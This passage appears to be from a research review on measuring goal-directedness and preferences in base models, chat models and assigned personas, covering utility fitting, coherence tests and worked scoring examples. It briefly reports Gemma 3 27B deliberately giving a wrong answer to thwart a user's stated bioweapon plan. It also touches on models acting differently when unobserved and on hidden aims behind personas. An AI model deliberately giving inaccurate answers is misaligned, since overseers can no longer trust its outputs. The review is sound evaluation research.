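*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an observer can extract a model of the environment from the policy of an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends this to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything. These results are compatible with Bellot and colleagues' limit because the observer can test the agent on many goals, which reveals much more than watching it pursue one. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that the policy no longer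 determines the world model when the agent falls short on some of the goals.

The assumptions fit a base model badly, since it has no obvious utility to maximise over all prompts. That may make it easier to predict, because evaluators can forecast its replies to many new prompts without reference to goals, just by assuming it continues text like its training data. The limit matters more for a chat model or persona that does act like an agent. Evaluators can easily reduce the uncertainty by running the model on more prompts, but not for situations they can't stage convincingly, such as a real opportunity to act without oversight.

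## Preference tests on base models, chat models and assigned personas

In a preference test, researchers ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then check whether a single utility function predicts its answers. The test supplies no goal, whereas GD and the grid study both take the goal from the prompt. Researchers have run preference tests on chat models, on chat models with assigned personas and, in at least one case, on a base model, so these tests come closest to a direct comparison of the three.

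### One utility function for thousands of choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked ten times with the outcomes in each order and used the answers to estimate the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

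They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) to allow for inconsistent answers:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time. The soft-optimal rule in MEG works similarly, but with a different shape of noise.

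The coherence score is the share of held-out pairs for which the fitted utilities predict the outcome the model usually picks. GPT-4o scored 92.0%, while a program that answered at random scored 50.3%. Across models, the score had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. The largest models had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in less than 1% of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. But MMLU, like the preference test, is multiple-choice, so some of the correlation may reflect skill at answering with letters.

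Because the test uses new pairs, a utility function can't pass just by being fitted to choices already seen. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a table of GPT-4o's choices would take 124,750 bits. A ranking of the outcomes takes about 3,800 bits, and recording which 8% of pairs it predicts incorrectly takes about 50,000 more. The ranking therefore shortens the description by more than half, which is good evidence that the answers have real structure.

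However, the structure doesn't have to be a goal. A program that always picked the longer description would score almost 100%, because length also ranks the options. Like MEG, the coherence score compares a utility function only with chance.

Some of Mazeika and colleagues' other results are evidence against the models choosing by a rule as shallow as length. They asked models about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and found that more capable models valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But a system could produce both results just by answering as a sensible person would.

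### Wording, order and forced answers

*Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that forcing a choice between two options introduces artefacts and makes answers very sensitive to framing. It cites research in which models shifted from "protective" to "personal" values once they had more than two options.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording affected the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all versions. These checks largely address the concern about wording, but every version still forced a choice between two options.

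The order of the options matters more. Some models keep answering "A" whichever outcome is listed first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it had a consistent preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as an even split, and it improved the fit for a wide range of models.

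A fixed bias towards "A" that only strong preferences overcome would produce the same pattern. In either case, the outcomes are close in value, so averaging is reasonable. But the high scores apply to averaged answers, and a single answer, with the options in one order, will match the model's fitted utilities less reliably.

Software that records only the letter of a model's answer can also miss why the model chose it. In an example from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a user announced a plan to build a bioweapon, and Gemma 3 27B then had to answer a multiple-choice question about viruses with one letter. The model gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan.

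### Improving an outcome step by step

Someone who prefers a job to a holiday should still prefer the job if its pay goes up. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied this idea to outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, which passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves.

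On average, only 59.5% of curves passed across the 16 model configurations. The models picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which versions were better. A model might therefore prefer a better version to a worse one, yet choose the better one less often than the worse one when each is paired with the same alternative.

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size either. With reasoning off, the pass rate was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Turning reasoning on raised these rates by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered the rate for the chat model GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%.

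The pass rate is a poor summary of coherence, however, because a flat curve also passes. A model that rejects all seven versions in favour of the fixed outcome passes because its win rate stays at zero and so never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant trend, 58.0%. Its average win rates hardly changed from the worst version to the best. Ajayi and colleagues have good evidence that a single utility function leaves out some of what models do, but their ranking partly rewards models for making the same choice whichever version is offered.

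### A base model and its chat version

Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models for most of their experiments. Ajayi and colleagues included one base model, GLM-4.5 Base, which they can compare with GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

| Measure | GLM-4.5 Base | GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curves that never fall | 10.1% | 79.5% |
| Fit of the closest curve without reversals (R²) | 0.964 | 0.957 |
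| Curves with a significant trend | 87.4% | 79.1% |

The base model is far less coherent than the chat model by pass rate, but it responds to improvements at least as regularly by the other two measures. If the six steps of a curve were independent, the pass rates would imply a 68% chance of getting each step right for the base model and 96% for the chat model. At the base model's error rate, most seven-point curves fail, even when each drop is tiny.

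The scoring method may explain some of the gap. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by its log-probabilities but had the chat models print answers at temperature zero. A chat model that gives the same answer every time produces win rates near 0, 0.5 or 1, with many ties, which count as passes. If the base model's log-probabilities gave finely graded win rates, even a drop from 0.412 to 0.411 would count as a failure. A fair comparison would score both models by log-probability on the same prompts and ignore drops below a fixed size.

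Base models are hard to test this way because the question is about what "you" would prefer, and a base model has no default character for "you" to refer to. Reading only the probabilities of "A" and "B" avoids unusable replies, but it doesn't establish whose preference the answer expresses. A prompt that introduces a respondent would establish this, but the test would then measure that persona's preferences.

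If the base model imitates a mixture of people, its preferences can be incoherent even when each person's are coherent. Suppose a third of the people rank a pay rise first, a holiday second and a shorter week last. Another third rank the holiday first, the shorter week second and the pay rise last, and the rest rank the shorter week first, the pay rise second and the holiday last. The model then prefers the pay rise to the holiday, the holiday to the shorter week, and the shorter week to the pay rise, each with probability two thirds. No utility function fits these preferences, because they form a cycle.

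Nearly everyone prefers health to illness. On outcomes like these, a base model could get a high coherence score just by predicting what people would choose.

### One model, several utility functions

Assigned personas are easier to test. In one experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, a chat model answered the questions after a line such as "You are Joe Biden." Changing the name was enough to give the same weights a very different utility function. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

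In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked chat models which of two tasks they would rather complete. The tasks included maths problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices of Gemma-3-27B with no persona and under six persona prompts, including a mathematician, a strategist and an evil character. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with those of the default Assistant.

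Such shifts are less surprising when the prompt describes the persona's tastes. The mathematician's prompt, for instance, includes a preference for solving one hard problem over writing a thousand words of prose, so part of the new utility function comes from following instructions. The politicians are a clearer test because their prompt gave only a name and the model had to supply the views.

Gilg and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the Assistant's utilities from the model's activations, then applied it while the model played other personas. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions for the evil persona should have correlated with that persona's utilities at about −0.146, but the actual correlation was +0.243. For all 42 ordered pairs of different personas, a probe trained on the first persona predicted the second's utilities better than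 the first's own utilities did.

This suggests that the personas partly share a way of representing how attractive a task is, even when they disagree about which tasks are attractive. The shared part may be small, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, but it does affect choices. The average chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 5% to 95%, depending on whether the probe's direction was added to that task's activations and subtracted from the other's, or the reverse.

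The result may not hold for all models. Adding the direction didn't have this effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and probes didn't transfer between that model's Assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist.

A high coherence score for a persona means that one ranking predicts its answers to many questions, including new ones of the same kind. It does not show that the network producing the persona has the same preferences, because the network can produce another persona with nearly opposite ones. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes "preference rigidity", the consistency of preferences across tasks, as one dimension of agency. As with MEG, a network could score low on preference rigidity across all prompts while each of its personas scored high.

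If one underlying agent played all the personas, its own preferences might leave a common trace in their choices. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such a trace. This is only weak evidence against the view that the network has aims of its own behind the Assistant, because an agent that imitated its personas accurately would leave little trace. Finding a trace wouldn't prove that the network has such aims either, since personas learned from the same text could share preferences without a common agent.

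It can also be unclear whether the model has taken on a persona or the Assistant is acting one out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing a secret service agent and including stage directions, as if writing fiction. Telling the model that it could stop roleplaying almost always ended such roles. When the researchers told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get it to drop that identity. An evaluator could repeat a preference test after telling the model to stop roleplaying and see whether the Assistant's utilities return.

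### Speaking and acting

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that it is especially hard to attribute beliefs and intentions to language models in simple conversations. An observer can check an animal's signals against what it does next. If a dog whines at the door as though it needs to relieve itself, then plays in the garden, the observer has reason to doubt the signal. A model's speech and actions can't be clearly separated in a conversation, because its text is both its report of what it wants and the only thing it does.

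A model that says it would rather receive a kayak than a horse receives neither, so its MEG towards receiving the kayak is zero. A fitted utility function therefore describes how a model ranks descriptions of outcomes. Another experiment is needed to test whether the model would act to bring those outcomes about.

Gilg and colleagues' task choices are slightly closer to action, since the model chooses work that it would then do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests the link between preference and action more directly. It first fits utilities to models' choices, and all 28 fits predict more than 85% of new choices. Each model then does the same task twice, once with the promise of an outcome that ranks high in its fitted utilities if it succeeds, and once with the promise of an outcome that ranks low. Judges compare the two results without knowing which outcome was promised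 for each.

The paper reports that preferences fitted to a model's answers can fail to work as incentives. This weakens the case for treating the fitted utilities as goals, but the result has other possible explanations. The model may not believe it will get the promised reward, or it may already be working as well as it can. A better reward could not draw more effort from a model with a GD score of 1 for the assigned task.

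### Choosing which potion to brew

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game, where a player's choices have consequences. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions as a goal, then guesses which ingredients to add and in what order. The recipes stay the same throughout, and some contain clues to others. A surprise test at the end covers all six potions and two new ones. Neither people nor models received a reward for learning the recipes.

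People succeeded in brewing their chosen potion 40% of the time, and scored 64% when the test covered the same six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they had kept brewing potions they already knew how to make. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly perfectly on the test of the six potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, but improved when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves.

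The models' goals also varied less from run to run than people's goals varied from person to person. Three of the five models tended to choose whichever potion came first on the list, a bias that people didn't show. A device hypothesis predicts this bias more naturally than a goal hypothesis does.

Asking Gemini and GPT-5 to act as the human participants, who were university students, made little difference. This prompt described the participants' situation but, unlike the mathematician's prompt, did not specify which goals they would choose. Encouraging models to reason step by step raised their success rates, but most of the differences in goal selection remained.

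These differences from people don't show that the models are less goal-directed. Assuming that a player wants the next potion to succeed would probably let us predict GPT-5's choices better than those of a person who keeps trying unfamiliar recipes. But that person may be pursuing a longer-term goal, such as learning all six recipes. Molinaro and colleagues measured how closely the models resembled people. Comparing goal-directedness would require fitting both goals to each player's choices and scoring the predictions.

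## Whether the measures agree on the same predictor

Researchers have tested most of the measures on different systems, so their results don't show whether the measures agree. One way to check is to apply the published formulas to one predictor small enough to score by hand, as in the example below. The example is an original calculation, not an experimental result.

### A predictor that plays two mice

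The predictor completes one kind of sentence. The text gives the side the cheese is on, which is left or right equally often, and the predictor prints the side the mouse walks to. It learned from stories about seekers, which always walk to the cheese, and avoiders, which always walk the other way. It can play in four ways:

- The prompted seeker has a prompt that introduces a seeker.
- The prompted avoider has a prompt that introduces an avoider.
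- The even mix has a prompt that names no character, and the predictor picks one at random for every decision.
- The tuned predictor has had further training. With no character named, it plays the seeker in 95% of decisions and the avoider in the rest.

The first three share the same weights. The tuned predictor is a crude stand-in for a chat model with a default character.

| Version | MEG towards cheese, per decision | GD | Agent posterior, 10 moves | Agent posterior, 100 moves | Kosoy's *g* |
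| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted seeker | 0.69 nats | 1 | 0.77 | 0.96 | Near 0 |
| Prompted avoider | 0.69 nats | −1 | 0.77 | 0.96 | Near 0 |
| Even mix | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.80 | Near 0 |
| Tuned predictor | 0.49 nats | 0.9 | 0.77 or 0.62 | 0.89 | Near 0 |

For a known goal, MEG depends only on how well the system achieves it. The seeker always gets the cheese, so it scores the full ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The even mix gets it half the time, the same as choosing at random, so it scores zero. The tuned predictor's entropy is 0.20 nats, so it scores 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 nats.

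GD requires a goal and a test of ability. Here the goal is to get the cheese, and in a separate test the predictor always names the correct side. A predictor that fully used that ability would get the cheese every time, while one that moved at random would get it half the time. The tuned predictor gets it 95% of the time, so its score is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9.

MEG, GD and the posterior after 100 moves all rank the seeker first, the tuned predictor second and the even mix last. But no fixed factor converts one score into another. The tuned predictor loses 10% of the maximum GD for its slips and 29% of the maximum MEG, because MEG's logarithmic score penalises rare surprises heavily. A mouse that gets the cheese 60% of the time has 20% of the maximum GD but only 3% of the maximum MEG.

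GD also depends on the cause of a slip, but MEG does not. If the tuned predictor always played the seeker but misread the cheese's position 5% of the time in both the ability test and the task, its GD would rise to 1 while its MEG would still be 0.49.

The measures disagree most about the avoider. MEG and the posterior each give it the same value as the seeker, because missing the cheese every time is as regular as getting it every time. GD gives it the lowest possible score here. With the sign change that MacDermott and colleagues suggest for policies that do worse than random, MEG would also rank the avoider lowest.

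### Confidence and degree

The posterior measures an observer's confidence, so it changes as the record gets longer. Take ten moves by the prompted seeker, with the cheese on each side five times. Under Orseau and colleagues' agent hypothesis, the mouse pursues cheese with an unknown error rate, and ten correct moves out of ten have a probability of 1/11. Under the device hypothesis, the mouse has an unknown habit for each side. Five identical moves have a probability of 1/6 for each side, or 1/36 for both. The posterior is

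(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47 = 0.77.

After 100 moves, the same calculation gives 2,601/2,702 = 0.96. The seeker is no more directed at the cheese than it was after ten moves, and its MEG per decision and GD haven't changed.

In 60% of ten-move runs, the tuned predictor never walks away from the cheese, and the observer then can't distinguish it from the seeker. If it walks away once, the posterior is 0.62.

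The even mix is harder to explain. Suppose it moves towards the cheese in three of five moves when the cheese is on the left, and in two of five when the cheese is on the right. This record has a probability of 1/2,772 under the agent hypothesis and 1/3,600 under the device hypothesis, so the posterior probability of the agent hypothesis is 3,600/6,372 = 0.56. Under blind guessing, the record has a probability of 1/1,024, which is higher than under either hypothesis.

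The problem gets worse with more data. After 100 moves, split evenly on both sides, the posterior for agency is 0.80, which is higher than the seeker's after ten moves. The agent hypothesis has one unknown error rate, while the device hypothesis has a separate unknown rate for each side. When the moves contain no pattern, the extra rate doesn't improve the fit, so the device hypothesis is penalised more. For an even split, the odds in favour of agency grow roughly as the square root of the number of moves, and the posterior reaches 0.98 by 10,000 moves. In a real record, the two sides would differ slightly by chance, which would help the device hypothesis, but usually not enough to stop the growth.

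In Orseau and colleagues' grid, the random walker got a posterior of only 0.08. So behaviour with no pattern can get a high or a low posterior, depending on how much has to be learned from the data under each list of hypotheses.

Chance can inflate an estimate of MEG too. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can replace the exact average in the formula with an average over recorded runs, and they call the result unbiased. That is true for a fixed rationality parameter β, but the observer has to fit β to the same runs, which pushes the estimate up. For the even mix, whose true score is zero, the average estimate falls from 0.05 nats per decision with ten recorded moves to about 0.005 with 100.

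### Totals and averages

MEG adds up over decisions. The seeker scores 6.93 nats over ten decisions and the tuned predictor scores 7.42 over fifteen, so comparing totals would rank the tuned predictor higher even though it is the less reliable mouse. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a larger decision problem gives more opportunity to see such evidence. On that interpretation the totals are fine, but they don't measure how goal-directed each mouse is.

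Dividing by the number of decisions fixes this example but causes problems in others. Suppose the seeker also makes nine choices that have nothing to do with cheese, such as which tune to hum. Its total stays at 0.69 nats because those choices contribute nothing, but its average falls to 0.07. A language model chooses hundreds of tokens in a long reply, perhaps only a few of which matter to a given goal. Comparing two models by their averages therefore requires counting the same kinds of decisions for both.

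GD avoids this problem because it is a ratio. If the tuned predictor makes ten times as many decisions, its actual, best and random returns all grow tenfold, so its score stays at 0.9.

### A character that lasts

A story usually keeps the same main character from one sentence to the next, so suppose now that the predictor selects a seeker or an avoider at the start of each run, without naming it, and simulates that character for all ten decisions. Its prompt includes the earlier moves. Half of the runs end with ten pieces of cheese and half with none.

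If the utility function gives one point per piece, MEG is zero, because the average is five pieces, the same as for random moves. But a utility function over the number of pieces could instead reward getting the same outcome on every move, which gives the maximum to both ten pieces and none. A mouse with that goal could start either way and would then have to continue as it began. Assuming this goal predicts the first move no better than chance and the other nine perfectly, for a score of 9 × ln 2 = 6.24 nats out of a possible 6.93.

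An evaluator who searched for the best-fitting goal would therefore find one that fits almost perfectly, but it is doubtful that the predictor has that goal. A predictor that works out which character it is reading about and continues the text accordingly will produce runs of similar outcomes as a by-product. Base models do this all the time, so an evaluator searching over utility functions can easily mistake skill at continuing text for a preference for consistency.

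An intervention could distinguish the two explanations by letting the mouse set out towards the cheese on its first move, then having the wind blow it to the other side. A predictor with the goal of similar outcomes would now need the mouse to miss the cheese nine more times. If the predictor is instead continuing a story about a seeker, the mouse will keep walking towards the cheese.

The agent posterior depends on how the observer divides the record. Every run of ten moves gives odds of 36 to 11 in favour of agency, whichever character the predictor is playing. If the observer treats five seeker runs and five avoider runs as records of ten separate systems, the combined odds are about 141,000 to 1. If the observer pools the same runs into one record of 100 moves, the posterior is 0.80, the value for the even mix, which corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1.

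### Credit for an easy task

Kosoy's *g* is near zero for all four versions, because a very short program can do as well as any of them. For the seeker, the program only has to print the side where the cheese is.

The seeker gets the maximum score on both MEG and GD because neither measure depends on how hard the right move was to find. A mouse that solves a long maze cannot score higher on GD than one that turns towards cheese in plain view. The maze-solving mouse can have a higher MEG, but only because it makes more decisions or has more options at each one. Kosoy's *g* could in principle distinguish between the two mice, if no short program solved the maze equally well.

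Whether the posterior counts simple success as goal-directed depends on which devices the observer considers, as in the chess example. The calculation so far included only devices with vague habits, which had to be estimated from the record. If the observer adds the exact rule "go to the side with the cheese" and gives it a tenth of the device hypothesis's prior weight, the posterior for the seeker after 100 moves is 0.09 instead of 0.96, because a simple reflex now explains its moves.

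Xu and Rivera's ratio, which compares how often random rewards and random choices produce a policy, gives another answer. The mouse can follow four fixed rules: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. If the random reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, seeking it is best half the time and avoiding it is best the other half. Each of these two rules then has a probability of 1/2, against 1/4 under random choice, and scores 2. If every combination of the cheese's side and the mouse's move has its own random reward, all four rules are equally likely to be best, and each scores 1. The ratio therefore depends on the choice of outcomes much as MEG depends on the choice of target variables.

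The purpose of the score determines whether an easy success should count. "It goes to the cheese" is an excellent summary for predicting what the mouse will do next, even if a reflex could explain the behavior. But an evaluator worried about a system that finds ways around obstacles should give the reflex little credit.

### One set of weights, several scores

The same weights produce the seeker, the avoider and the even mix, so the differences in their scores must come from what the evaluator held fixed.

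Suppose half of all prompts name a seeker and half name an avoider. MEG towards cheese is 0.69 nats on each kind of prompt but zero over all prompts together, because the predictor gets the cheese half the time overall. For a single goal and one kind of decision, the pooled MEG can be lower than the average of the characters' scores but never higher. By contrast, the pooled GD in this example is 0, which is exactly the average of the seeker's 1 and the avoider's −1.

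Adding the name in the prompt to the target variables raises the pooled MEG to 0.69 nats, because a utility function can then reward cheese for seekers and no cheese for avoiders. This change is like adding the instruction in the lamp example.

The scores also depend on the mix of prompts. If 95% of users ask for a seeker and the rest for an avoider, the original predictor gets the cheese 95% of the time. Its MEG is then 0.49 nats and its GD is 0.9, the same as the tuned predictor's, even though the tuned predictor's preference comes from its weights and the original's apparent preference comes from its users. Removing the names from the prompts would show the difference, because the original's score would fall to zero and the tuned predictor's would not. An evaluator who scores a chat model on records of ordinary use needs such a test to tell the two cases apart.

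The score also depends on the baseline. A persona can look strongly goal-directed against blind guessing even if it barely changes what the model does by default. Measured against the tuned predictor's default, the seeker persona improves the prediction by only ln(1/0.95) = 0.05 nats per decision, while the avoider persona improves it by ln(1/0.05) = 3.00 nats.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, made this kind of comparison with real models. They turned books and scripts into simulated story worlds and had language models play the characters from a chosen point onwards. At every decision, they compared the character's action with what the same model produced without the persona. In three-quarters of the decisions, the model's default action was one the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the model without the persona acted more cautiously than the character would have.

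So scoring against chance would credit many of these characters with choices the model makes by default. Similarly, if a model playing David, the colleague who spoils Linda's chances, decides not to sabotage her, a low score for David's goal could reflect the model's cautious habits rather than the character.

A model's deployment setting can have a similar effect, even without a named character. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that the same model's measured preferences and values change with deployment context. A preference score may therefore apply to the model only in the setting where it was tested.

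Kosoy has a conjecture that bears on how far personas and models can differ on *g*. One can view a policy that acts at random as a lottery over fixed policies, as the even mix is a lottery over mice. The conjecture is that the average *g* of the policies drawn can't exceed a fixed multiple of the lottery's complexity. If it holds, a simple predictor can only rarely produce strongly goal-directed characters. For a large language model, the limit is too loose to rule out much.

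These scores cannot show whether the network has aims of its own, because an agent that imitated both mice perfectly would get the same scores.

### Published evidence on agreement

No published study appears to have computed more than one of MEG, the agent posterior, GD and Kosoy's *g* on the same language model. The best evidence of agreement comes from Everitt and colleagues, who found that eight chat models ranked similarly on their block tasks and on two simpler signs of persistence, rebuilding a fallen tower and taking repeated readings. They consider this notable because language models are usually very sensitive to prompt wording.

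The researchers judged the match from trends in their plots and dropped models that failed to understand a task. With eight models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to reach the usual level of statistical significance, so a rough similarity between two rankings is modest evidence that the measures agree.

The match that Everitt and colleagues found between GD and the number of readings is more convincing because the GD formula works slightly against it. The readings come from the height test, which is also used to estimate each model's ability. A model that takes more readings there will usually get a higher ability estimate, which lowers its GD unless it is equally careful in the main task.

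However, all three are signs of persistence in the same block world, so their agreement doesn't show that GD would agree with MEG. The same study contains evidence that the two would often disagree. For models that do better than chance on the same task, MEG towards tower height ranks them in the same order as the height of their towers. Everitt and colleagues report that performance on the main tasks followed the GD order only weakly.

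GD and MEG can disagree, as they do for the three imaginary builders in the discussion of GD, who built the same towers but had GD scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If we count the choice of tower as the decision, MEG towards height is 0.29 nats for all three. Everitt and colleagues would regard this as a fault in MEG, because they argue that most measures in AI safety, including MEG and the agent posterior, treat goal-directedness as a tendency to achieve a goal and so fail to distinguish it from capability.

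Even the two MEG scores from CliffWorld agree only partly. As the agent became more random, both scores fell almost together. When the agent stayed perfect and only the size of the goal varied, the two scores' rankings of the tasks had a correlation of exactly zero, and they disagreed about which task gave the strongest evidence of a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues also compare their measure with the definition in *Discovering Agents*, using the example of the mouse and its cheese. That definition requires someone to label the variables that set how other variables behave as mechanisms. It identifies an agent only when these labels are included, although the causal model is essentially the same without them. The mouse's MEG is the same in both cases.

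For a stone, MEG is zero but GD is undefined. The stone's actual, best and random returns are all zero, so the GD formula divides zero by zero. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone in place of the mouse and nevertheless suggest that GD could in theory handle such cases, since it allows for limited ability.

Such disagreements are consistent with Rajcic and Søgaard's reading of Dennett, on which several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. But most of the differences between the scores have specific causes that evaluators can usually identify, such as the length of the record or the choice of baseline.

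Even simple measures can disagree about the same language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal slightly less often when one of two equally short routes held a useless key, but a larger share of its moves were correct (76.0% with the key, 74.3% without it). Both differences could be due to chance, but they could also both be real, because a few bad runs can lower the success rate while the average move improves.

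Economists call agreement between different measures of the same thing convergent validity. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) tests it for language models by asking how much tax they would accept in nine scenarios. Different statistical methods gave consistent results, but this is a weak test because they all used the same answers. Results were much less consistent when the question was asked in different ways. Asked for the highest tax it would accept, Haiku, a model from Anthropic, gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 a year. In a yes-or-no vote, it accepted $3,000 every time, even though the prompt gave it a lower income. Asking for the highest tax was also unreliable in itself, since letting Haiku reason before answering multiplied its figures by 2.8.

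Similar gaps appear between what models say they value and what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) separates the principles a model states when asked general questions from the choices it makes in detailed situations. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews several such studies, including one that compared the two directly and found that they diverged substantially. A utility function fitted to a model's stated preferences may therefore imply a different goal from one fitted to its actions, even if both fit well.

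The tax study also suggests how to compare measures of goal-directedness. Computing MEG and the agent posterior from the same moves would be easy, but agreement between them would be weak evidence because both would reflect those moves. A stronger test would score several models by MEG in one environment and by GD in another, then check whether both measures ranked the models in the same order. The test could include a base model if the prompts for both environments set up the same character. A further run with no character named would show how much of each score was due to the prompt.
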